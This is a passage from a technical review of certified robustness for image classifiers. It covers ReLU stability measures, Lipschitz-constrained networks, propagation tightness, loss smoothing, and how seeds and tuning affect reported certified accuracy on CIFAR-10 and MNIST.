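| With RS loss | 53.8% | 98.8% | 91.2% | 38.9% |

The four networks have almost the same ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, and between 52% and 57% of their neurons are stable. Yet the verifier certified none of the images for two of them and 38.9% for another. This may be because the RS loss, which penalises the product of the bounds, made the remaining unstable neurons much easier to relax. Sparser weights could also have helped. The paper doesn't report relaxation errors, so we can't tell.

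A network with fewer unstable neurons can have much lower certified accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiments, pruning half the activations by size left 7.4% of neurons unstable, and certified accuracy was 4.2%. Grafting 30% of the neurons left 10.4% unstable, but certified accuracy was 59.4%. Both networks had about 99% ordinary accuracy, and their accuracy under attack differed by about one point.

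The best evidence that stability matters comes from Chen and colleagues, who varied which neurons they grafted. They always replaced half the ReLUs in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but changed how much weight they gave to each neuron's instability and influence when choosing which to replace.

| Rule for choosing neurons | Unstable | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
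|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least influence | 10.4% | 2.1% | 82.4% | 64.3% |
| Both, equally weighted | 6.4% | 14.5% | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| Both, instability weighted double | 4.3% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 47.7% |
| Most instability | 4.1% | 38.7% | 59.4% | 45.8% |

Removing the right ReLUs made the network easier to verify. The number of grafted neurons can't explain the difference in certified accuracy, because it is the same in every row. Greater robustness can't explain it either, because accuracy under attack fell by more than 18 points while certified accuracy rose by more than 36.

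However, grafting made neurons linear and also damped them. The learned slopes a in the grafted networks were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so a grafted neuron passed on only a fraction of any change in its input, while an active ReLU passes on all of it. If the grafted neurons were the ones with the widest intervals, damping them would also have tightened the bounds in later layers. Fixing every slope at 1 would separate these two effects, though it might reduce accuracy further.

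With certified training on CIFAR-10, the best magnitude-pruned network reached 46.3% certified accuracy with the RS loss and 50.1% without it. Both networks kept 13% of their convolutional weights. The RS loss still reduced the paper's measure of instability, the sum of −l·u over all neurons, more than NRSLoss did. A network can lower this sum by rescaling, which may be why the sum was a poor guide to certified accuracy.

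NRSLoss did better, raising certified accuracy over magnitude pruning alone by 0.5 points on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 1.0 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Sparsity varied in these comparisons, and the networks with a stability penalty had no weight decay while the others had a little. With adversarial training, sparsity was equal at 3% of weights, and NRSLoss added 1.5 to 2.5 points to magnitude pruning. Adding it to HYDRA, a different pruning method, raised certified accuracy on two datasets but lowered it by one point on SVHN. The stability term therefore seems to help a little, but much less than pruning.

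Comparisons should also hold ordinary accuracy constant. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest CIFAR-10 network in four ways and kept ordinary accuracy between 69.0% and 69.8%. At ε = 2/255, accuracy under attack was also similar, between 54.3% and 56.7%.

| Fine-tuning method | Stable neurons | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 53.0% | 38.5% |
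| RS loss | 60.9% | 44.5% |
| Behaviour consistency | 77.6% | 46.0% |

Raising the share of stable neurons from about 51% to 61% coincided with a five-point gain in certified accuracy. Raising it by another 17 points coincided with a gain of only 1.5 points, or three images out of 200.

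## Do measures of whole layers predict better than measures of single neurons?

Measures of whole layers predict certified accuracy no better than measures of single neurons. Propagation tightness, for instance, compares IBP's output box with the best possible one. On CIFAR-10, greater tightness was associated with lower certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 but higher certified accuracy at 8/255. The advantage of whole-layer measures is that a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant gives a certificate directly, which neuron counts and variances generally can't.

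### A certificate from one forward pass

Suppose a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L for Euclidean distance. If the input moves a distance t, the vector of scores moves at most Lt. The winning class loses its lead fastest when its score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount, Lt/√2 each. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 · Lt and can't reach zero before t = margin / (√2 · L), the certified radius given earlier. L is the same for every image, so once it has been computed, a single run of the network gives an image's margin and certificate.

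A good value for L is hard to find. The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far too large, and the excess can grow with depth. Suppose seven layers each double one of two signals and halve the other, alternating which one they double. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 2⁷ = 128. But one signal doubles four times and halves three times, and the other does the reverse, so the true value of L is 2. For a margin of 10, the certified radius is 0.055 with the product and 3.5 with the true value.

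Rescaling a single neuron can change the product, although rescaling whole layers doesn't. In the earlier two-layer example, the product was 6 and the true constant was 3. If we divide the first neuron's incoming weights by 3 and multiply its outgoing weights by 3, the network computes the same function, but the norms become 1 and 3, so the product falls to 3.

### Networks built to have a small constant

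A designer can avoid the loose product by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer magnifies a distance. Brau and colleagues group the designs by where they impose this limit:

- **In the loss.** A penalty pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. Training gets close to orthogonality but not all the way, so the constant is only roughly 1.
- **In the weights.** A formula turns freely learned parameters into a matrix of norm at most 1. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the parameter could be the angle of a rotation, because a rotation preserves lengths whatever the angle.
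- **In the optimiser.** Training starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

A network with a small Lipschitz constant L can still have low certified robustness, because its margins can also be small. Training therefore uses losses such as max(0, √2 · Lε − margin), where the margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. This loss reaches zero once the network certifies the image at radius ε.

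Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless we also know the network's Lipschitz constant.

These radii are Euclidean. The usual test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.14, which allows every pixel to change independently by only about 0.65/255. Certified accuracies at that radius can't be compared with the earlier results for pixel limits of 2/255 or 8/255.

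LipNeXt, a 2026 design that keeps its matrices orthogonal through the optimiser, scales these networks up to billion-parameter models. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images to the training data has raised certified accuracy by up to 8%. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about 5%. Brau and colleagues don't rank the designs, because the best choice depends on the architecture, the available memory and the target radius. Transformers are still a problem because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

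A certificate of this kind is only as reliable as the computed constant. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Such errors can be severe. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than that certification rate allows.

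### Local constants and neurons that drop out

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, including unrelated images. A local constant covers only the perturbation set around one image, so it can be smaller. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) computes an upper bound on the local constant efficiently enough to use during training.

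Their method uses interval bounds to find neurons whose output can't change within the perturbation set. For each inactive neuron, it deletes the neuron's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiplies the spectral norms of the smaller matrices. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so the result never exceeds the global product. In the two-layer example, if the first neuron is always off, the remaining norms are 1 and 2, so the bound falls from 6 to 2.

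This connects the Lipschitz constant to neuron stability, but only for inactive neurons. An active neuron passes changes on, so it stays in the matrices, as an unstable neuron does.

Huang and colleagues add a second way for a neuron to be constant by clipping each ReLU at a learned ceiling θ. A neuron whose lower bound is at least θ always outputs θ, so it can also be left out of the calculation. A penalty on max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l) encourages neurons to become constant at either 0 or θ. The clipped ReLU resembles the ParamRamp function of Lyu and colleagues, which also flattens out at a learned point.

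Most of the benefit came from training with the local bound. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, an eight-layer network trained with an earlier Lipschitz method, BCP, had a certified accuracy of 51.3%. Applying the local bound to the finished network raised this only to 51.8%. Training with the local bound raised certified accuracy to 54.3% and ordinary accuracy from 65.7% to 70.7%.

The network trained this way had more varying neurons than the BCP network, yet its local bound was tighter. Huang and colleagues infer that training removes the rows and columns that add most to the Lipschitz constant and lets other neurons vary, which helps ordinary accuracy. A count of constant neurons can't show this because it treats all neurons equally.

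The choice of activation function mattered more than the local bound did. Replacing ReLU with a clipped version of MaxMin, which outputs the larger of two numbers and then the smaller, raised certified accuracy from 54.3% to 60.7%. Without clipping, MaxMin only reorders its inputs, so it doesn't weaken the signal as ReLU does. It also has no on/off state, so counting unstable neurons couldn't have predicted the gain.

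The same experiments show how much the power method's accuracy matters. A network trained with two steps of the method from a random start at each update reached 76.7% ordinary accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Running the two steps from a saved starting point instead raised certified accuracy to the 54.3% above.

### What propagation tightness measures

Lipschitz bounds limit how far the output can move. Propagation tightness measures how much IBP exaggerates that movement. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define it for each output as

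τ = (width of the smallest box containing the true outputs) / (width of the box that IBP computes).

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its bounds are almost useless.

For a deep linear network, which has several weight matrices but no ReLUs, τ is the ratio of the true box's radius to IBP's. With two layers, these radii are |W₂W₁|ε and |W₂||W₁|ε, as given earlier. In the earlier two-neuron network with both neurons on, the first input reaches the output along two paths whose weights, 1 and −1, cancel. The true radius is 2ε and IBP's is 4ε, so τ = 0.5.

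ReLU networks behave like this when the perturbation is too small to switch any neuron. Mao and colleagues use this small-perturbation value, called local tightness, because the exact value takes too much computation in larger networks. Local tightness can be wrong when neurons switch. At ε = 0.5, the two-neuron network's output ranges from 0.6 to 2.6, while IBP gives −0.4 to 2.8, so the exact tightness is 0.63. The error was much smaller in a three-layer MNIST network, at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

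IBP is exact (τ = 1) for a two-layer linear network on every input box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have weights of opposite sign, so that no paths cancel. Networks with only non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some with negative weights.

The condition severely limits what a network can compute. For example, a two-layer linear network with τ = 1 and no zero weights cannot make its first output rise with both inputs while its second rises with the first input and falls with the second. More generally, when the layers' combined matrix is d × d and no zeros are involved, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs are free, or 19 of 100 for d = 10. Mao and colleagues argue that this restriction explains why training for exact IBP bounds reduces ordinary accuracy so much.

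With random initial weights, a sum over d hidden neurons grows like √d because positive and negative terms partly cancel. IBP adds absolute values, so its sum grows like d. In a wide two-layer linear network, the ratio of the first sum to the second is about √(π / 2d), or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. Quadrupling the hidden layer's width halves this ratio.

Increasing depth reduces tightness much more than increasing width. Each pair of layers multiplies the limit on tightness by another such factor, so with six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, tightness is at most about 0.0002. Choosing smaller initial weights doesn't help, because both boxes shrink in proportion. In experiments on randomly initialised ReLU networks, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

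A theorem for linear networks shows that a small training step to reduce the difference between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss doesn't reduce tightness. The theorem requires strong assumptions, including that every entry of the network's combined matrix has the same tightness. But the experiments agree with it. In a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, IBP training raised tightness as ε grew, up to 0.98, while adversarial training barely changed it.

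Width has a different role after training. Mao and colleagues consider a linear layer that compresses images to k numbers and a second that reconstructs them. Even when k numbers are enough to reconstruct the images exactly, the boxes around them grow. For k = 100 and very large images, IBP multiplies a box's radius by about 64, and even the tightest possible box has a radius about eight times the original. A layer as wide as the image can avoid this growth by copying its input. Networks trained with IBP may therefore need to be wider than is necessary to represent the data.

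Estimating the IBP half of the ratio takes very little compute. We replace every weight with its absolute value, drop the biases and ReLUs, and run the input radii through the network once. The result is never smaller than IBP's radius, because a ReLU can't widen an interval. ForwAbs, a substitute for the IBP loss in training, also takes only one network evaluation.

However, penalizing IBP's radius is different from penalizing looseness, because halving the last layer's weights halves the radius but leaves tightness unchanged.

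### Are the tightest networks the best certified?

Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. COLT trains on tighter bounds and doesn't use IBP, IBP-R uses IBP only as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small box around an attack point. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training method | ε | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
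|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

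At both perturbation sizes, ordinary accuracy falls with every increase in tightness. The tightest network has the lowest certified accuracy at 2/255, but the two tightest have the highest at 8/255. Across the four methods with certified results, the rank correlation between tightness and certified accuracy is −0.8 at 2/255 and +0.8 at 8/255. Four networks are far too few for a precise estimate, and Mao and colleagues report no repeated runs, but tightness can't rank networks by certified accuracy on its own because the correlation changes sign.

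The likely reason is the trade-off described earlier for stable neurons. Making proofs easier lowers ordinary accuracy, so the trade-off is worthwhile only when perturbations are large enough that loose bounds would otherwise prevent many proofs.

Mao and colleagues also varied the size of SABR's box, as Müller and colleagues had done, in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. As they shrank the box, tightness fell and both ordinary and certified accuracy rose, until the box was 40% of full size and tightness dropped below 0.5. The network with the highest certified accuracy therefore had IBP bounds that were far from exact.

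Wider networks can also have higher certified accuracy despite being less tight. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, widening the six hidden layers of an IBP-trained network from 100 to 400 neurons lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803 but raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%. Mao and colleagues write that widening their convolutional networks improved certified accuracy in all settings, but their results show one small drop, from 34.17% to 33.98%, for IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

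In CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers, where tightness was also lowest.

High tightness doesn't guarantee robustness either. The earlier network with margin relu(x + 1) − 1 has a tightness of 1, because its only neuron is always on and nothing can cancel, but its prediction changes within the perturbation set. Tightness indicates whether IBP's result can be trusted, but it doesn't measure the margin.

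### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results than training with IBP. In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with IBP and with two tighter methods. These were a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps linear relaxation in the loss throughout training, and CAP, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues call COAP. The table gives certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error that Lee and colleagues report. The last column shows a method they designed after studying the other three.

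| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.6% | 49.9% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| 4/255 | 37.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| 6/255 | 31.2% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 29.1% | 24.6% | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| 16/255 | 21.7% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 22.1% |

At ε = 2/255, the tighter methods score five to seven points higher than IBP. From ε = 6/255 upward, IBP scores higher than CAP. The same reversal occurs on MNIST, where CROWN-IBP is ahead at ε = 0.1 (97.9% to 96.5%) and IBP is ahead at ε = 0.3 (89.6% to 83.7%).

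Lee and colleagues certified each network with the bounds used to train it, so the comparison also depends on the verifier. This should favour the methods with tighter bounds. IBP still led at large perturbations, and a stronger verifier might have proved more about the IBP networks and narrowed their deficit at 2/255.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that tighter bounds produce a rougher loss. Gradient descent works best when a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the gradient. They prove an upper limit on the change in the gradient. For linear relaxation, this limit includes terms for how quickly the slopes of the bounding functions change as the weights change. These terms vanish for IBP because it bounds every ReLU by constants, whose slope is always zero.

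The measurements fit the theory. While ε was rising towards 8/255, the loss varied much more along the gradient for CAP and CROWN-IBP than for IBP. CAP began with a lower training loss than IBP (0.85 against 1.64) but finished with a slightly higher test error.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a rough loss arises. The network is y = relu(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a learned weight. For w near zero, the lowest possible output is 1. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 when w is slightly negative and to 1 when w is slightly positive. As w rises past zero, CROWN's lower bound jumps from 1 to 0, although the network has hardly changed, while IBP's bound stays at 1. The gradient does not reflect this jump.

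Lee and colleagues' new method sets more of these slopes to zero and uses one gradient step to keep the bound tight. It ranked first at every perturbation size in the table except 2/255, where it ranked second. A smooth loss alone wasn't enough. A variant that set the lower slope to zero for every unstable neuron had one, but its bounds were looser and it did worse.

Training can also combine the two properties by changing the loss over time. In a deeper CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, earlier work started with CROWN-IBP's loss, gradually switched to IBP's, and reached 33.1% certified accuracy. Using CROWN-IBP's loss throughout gave 26.7%, and the new method gave 31.6%. At 2/255, switching gave 47.7%, which was worse than the 53.8% from using CROWN-IBP's loss throughout.

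Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by smoothing the loss and leaving the bounds alone. Their summary of earlier work by Jovanović and colleagues (2022) names three obstacles to training with tight bounds: jumps in the loss, lack of smoothness, and sensitivity to small changes in the weights. Gaussian loss smoothing addresses all three by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

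smoothed loss = the average of loss(θ + σz), where z is standard Gaussian noise.

This noise is added to the weights during training, unlike the noise in randomized smoothing, which is added to the input. Averaging over the noise turns jumps in the loss into slopes and makes sharp local minima shallower. The noise level σ has to suit the network. On a small convolutional network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

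Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues approximated it in two ways. PGPE uses only loss values, while RGS uses gradients and runs up to 40 times as fast. The table gives certified accuracy, with the loosest bounds at the top. DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN.

| Bounds used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
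| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, tighter bounds gave better networks regardless of the approximation used. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss was limiting the tighter methods. But the benefit is smaller than the change in ranking suggests, because smoothing also made IBP worse. The best smoothed result is only 0.65 points better than ordinary IBP training.

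These experiments also imply that the tightness of a training method's bounds doesn't predict how well the finished network will certify, because the optimiser may not find good weights.

### How layer and neuron measures compare

The table compares the main measures by how much computation they need, what can be proved from them, how rescaling affects them, and how widely researchers have tested them.

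| Measure | Cost | Does it imply a guarantee? | Does rescaling alter it? | Evidence across networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons | One set of bounds per image | Only when there are none, and then only that linear relaxation will settle the case | No | Several training methods, with inconsistent rankings |
| Perturbation variance and USN metrics | Many network runs per image | No | Yes | USN metrics plotted for one layer of three networks |
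| Margin and product of layer norms | Layer norms once, then one run per image | Yes | Not for whole layers, but yes for single neurons | Several architectures and datasets |
| Margin and local Lipschitz bound | Bounds and new layer norms for each image | Yes | Not for whole layers, but yes for single neurons | A few convolutional networks on three datasets |
| Local propagation tightness | One gradient per class score and one run with absolute weights | No | No | Five training methods at two perturbation sizes, plus changes in width and depth |

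Huang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the local bound by skipping images that the global bound already certifies or that an attack can cause the network to misclassify. In their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, only 13.8% of images still needed the local bound. The power method still took an average of 137 steps to converge on one layer.

Rescaling doesn't change propagation tightness because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights always appear multiplied together along a path. This makes tightness safer than raw variance for comparing networks, but it doesn't remove the change of sign between 2/255 and 8/255.

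None of these measures has been tested on a large and varied collection of networks, as measures of generalization have. The lack of testing matters less for the Lipschitz certificates, because their validity follows from a theorem, but it still matters if we want to use a Lipschitz bound to predict what a different verifier could prove.

Huang and colleagues directly compared training for stable neurons with training for a small local constant. They adapted the RS loss of Xiao and colleagues to Euclidean perturbations and trained the same seven-layer CIFAR-10 architecture both ways, at a radius of 36/255.

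| Training | Verifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS loss | α,β-CROWN | 57.4% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Local Lipschitz bound | The same bound | 70.1% | 64.2% | 53.5% |

The RS network was easier to certify, with 1.3 points between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The other network had a gap of 10.7 points but a higher certified accuracy, because it classified many more images correctly. α,β-CROWN might have certified still more of them.

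## Are the reported gains larger than the differences between training runs?

Some reported gains are larger than the differences between training runs. With certified training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best methods beat plain IBP by about nine points, while changing only the seed usually changes the result by less than one point. At ε = 8/255, most differences between methods are no larger than the differences between seeds. Without certified training, results can vary by tens of points between seeds, and few studies of neuron measures report repeated runs.

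### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the random seed differed. They used ordinary training, with no attacks or bounds in the loss. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove each network robust on the first 100 test images. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the networks' scores on the first 50 images and on the other 50.

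| Dataset | ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
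| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The best and worst MNIST networks were 83 points apart, but the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. The second figure is small partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% (84% for Mars frost). This stopping rule makes the contrast between the two spreads less surprising, but it also means that the ten networks are well matched in ordinary accuracy.

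On MNIST, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. On Mars frost, the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. A standard formula for combining two halves implies that only about half the variance in the 100-image scores would carry over to new images. But with only ten networks, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.79.

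Le and Cao argue against picking the seed with the best certified result, since this amounts to tuning on the test set and the advantage may not last. The correlations on MNIST suggest that it often would for that dataset. A certificate also applies to only one network, so a user can reasonably train ten networks, choose the best on one set of images and measure it on another. But someone comparing two training methods needs the average over seeds.

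### From points to radii

The MNIST spread looks less extreme when converted to perturbation size. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to about 0.001 in ε. This means that changing the seed moves the radius the verifier can certify by roughly 14% (relative to 0.007), which produces a 29-point difference because the curve is so steep.

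For Mars frost at ε = 0.0006, the standard deviation is 5.9 points, and the mean falls by 5.9 points for each 0.0001 increase in ε. One standard deviation is therefore equivalent to a change of 0.0001 in ε, or about 17% of the radius. The two datasets are quite similar when the spread is measured relative to the radius, although their standard deviations in points differ by a factor of five.

The spread in percentage points also depends on the choice of ε. It is small when ε is tiny, because every network certifies almost every input, and when ε is large, because every network certifies almost none. Reporting certified accuracy at several values of ε would show whether two networks differ a lot or whether a small difference looks large because certified accuracy falls steeply near the chosen ε.

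### Which gains are in doubt?

Le and Cao compare their results with the largest gain in each of 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the largest standard deviations for MNIST (28.9) and Mars frost (11.8). But Mars frost has six standard deviations, and a more typical one, 6.0, exceeds only six of the 11 gains.

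A gain smaller than the standard deviation can still be real if there are enough runs. If seeds have a standard deviation of s and each method has k runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/k). For a gain g to be twice its standard error, each method needs

k = 8s² / g² runs.

Three runs are enough to establish a gain of half a point when s = 0.3. Establishing a gain of five points takes 12 runs when s = 6, and establishing a gain of ten points takes 67 runs when s = 28.9.

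The more serious problem with the comparison is that the 11 papers use certified training, randomized smoothing or networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. An ordinary loss doesn't include certification, so training can end at networks with very different certified accuracy, whereas a certified loss pushes every run towards the same goal. Shi and colleagues report a spread of only about 0.3 points for IBP-trained networks on CIFAR-10. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues repeated six certified training methods with three seeds on five benchmarks and found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.68 points. Seeds can't explain one of the 11 gains, the 7.26 points claimed for SABR, because SABR's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.22 points at ε = 2/255 and 0.62 at 8/255.

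The small spreads between runs apply to the work on batch normalisation, SABR's box size and propagation tightness, all of which used certified training. The four-point gain from adding batch normalisation to IBP training is much larger than these spreads.

Le and Cao's figures are the more relevant warning for ReLU stability losses, behaviour consistency and grafting, at least where those methods start from ordinary or adversarial training. Nobody seems to have measured how much results vary between training runs for such networks. The largest gains, from almost nothing to 46% or 82%, are unlikely to be luck, because adversarially trained networks consistently have near-zero certified accuracy at those perturbation sizes. Smaller gains could easily be luck, including the 0.4 points from the ReLU stability loss on CIFAR-10 and the differences of one or two images in the 154-image aircraft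 experiment.

### Gains that come from tuning

A new method can also score higher than its rivals because its designers tuned it more carefully. Mao and colleagues gave every method in *CTBENCH* the same code, network, verifier and time limit, and tuned each one systematically. Kaulen and colleagues later searched a wider range of settings, again with one network architecture for all methods. For each method, the table shows the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from earlier papers, the *CTBENCH* average and standard deviation over three seeds, and the highest value that Kaulen and colleagues list.

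| ε | Method | Earlier papers | Equal tuning (2025) | Wider search (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 52.85% | 55.32 ± 0.68% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 56.69 ± 0.58% | 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.62 ± 0.22% | 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.00 ± 0.37% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 34.97% | 34.99 ± 0.28% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 32.49 ± 0.18% | 34.41% |
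| 8/255 | SABR | 35.13% | 34.97 ± 0.62% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.44% | 35.23 ± 0.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrinks from 10.4 points to about 8.6 and is certainly real. Its lead over CROWN-IBP shrinks much more, from 9.3 points to 3.6, partly because Kaulen and colleagues used a slower but more effective version of CROWN-IBP's loss. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's half-point lead over IBP disappears. Similarly, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method led IBP by 0.52 points in earlier papers but by 0.15 in the main *CTBENCH* results. Averaged over three seeds, the lead was 0.08 points, less than one standard deviation.

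These are close to the best certified accuracies now available for small convolutional networks. The strongest CIFAR-10 result mentioned earlier is 66.04% at ε = 2/255, from the MTL-IBP network in the 2026 verification competition. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the wider search raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 27.49% in *CTBENCH* to 30.67%.

Minor training choices can affect results more than the seed does. Changing only the strength of a penalty on the weights' absolute values moved IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 between 54.1% and 56.0%. Differences in code also affect results. Mao and colleagues found that earlier implementations handled batch normalisation statistics incorrectly. When they ran IBP on a five-layer network with the same settings, it certified 92.9% of images in their own codebase and 81.8% in the older one.

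They also note that earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. For normally distributed results, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This difference is 0.2 to 0.6 points for the 2/255 networks in the table, but would be about 24 points for Le and Cao's MNIST networks at ε = 0.007.

If a paper tunes the weight of a new neuron penalty but copies the baseline's settings from an older paper, it could report a gain of a point or two even if the penalty did nothing useful to the neurons.

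### One setting or the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead of single settings because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that no other setting beats on both kinds of accuracy.

At 8/255, one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks has 56.1% ordinary and 34.3% certified accuracy, while one of their IBP networks has 51.0% and 35.4%. A table of certified accuracy alone would put IBP ahead by about one point and omit that its ordinary accuracy is about five points lower. When they merged the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all four methods contributed to the merged front at 8/255, but only SABR and MTL-IBP did at 2/255. They conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

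Luck also affects which settings are on the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting once during the search, and when they retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some fell behind others. The largest standard deviation was about half a point, so they treat only differences larger than that as meaningful.

Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set, as is common in this field, and then repeated the search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse in nearly every comparison. The researchers take this as evidence that published results are inflated, but holding out images may have left less data for training, which would also lower the results.

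### Neuron measures in equally tuned networks

The networks in *CTBENCH* allow a fairer comparison of unstable neurons because weak tuning is less likely to distort it. The table covers CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box. The sampled share counts neurons that switch under at least one of 50 random perturbations, so the true share lies between the two columns.

| Method | Unstable, sampled | Unstable, IBP bounds | Ordinary accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by branch and bound |
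|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 67.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 67.6% | 49.9% | 57.1% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 61.3% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 77.9% | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 77.1% | 0.7% | 64.2% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 78.8% | 0.6% | 64.4% |

Networks with a larger share of unstable neurons mostly have higher certified accuracy under branch and bound here (rank correlation +0.89, whichever column we use for the share). The share's rank correlation with ordinary accuracy is even higher, at +0.94. The share may therefore reflect how lightly each method constrains its network, since lighter constraints raise ordinary accuracy and leave more neurons unstable.

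The last two columns rank the six networks in exactly opposite orders. A measure that perfectly predicted how much robustness IBP can prove would therefore select the network that does worst under a stronger verifier.

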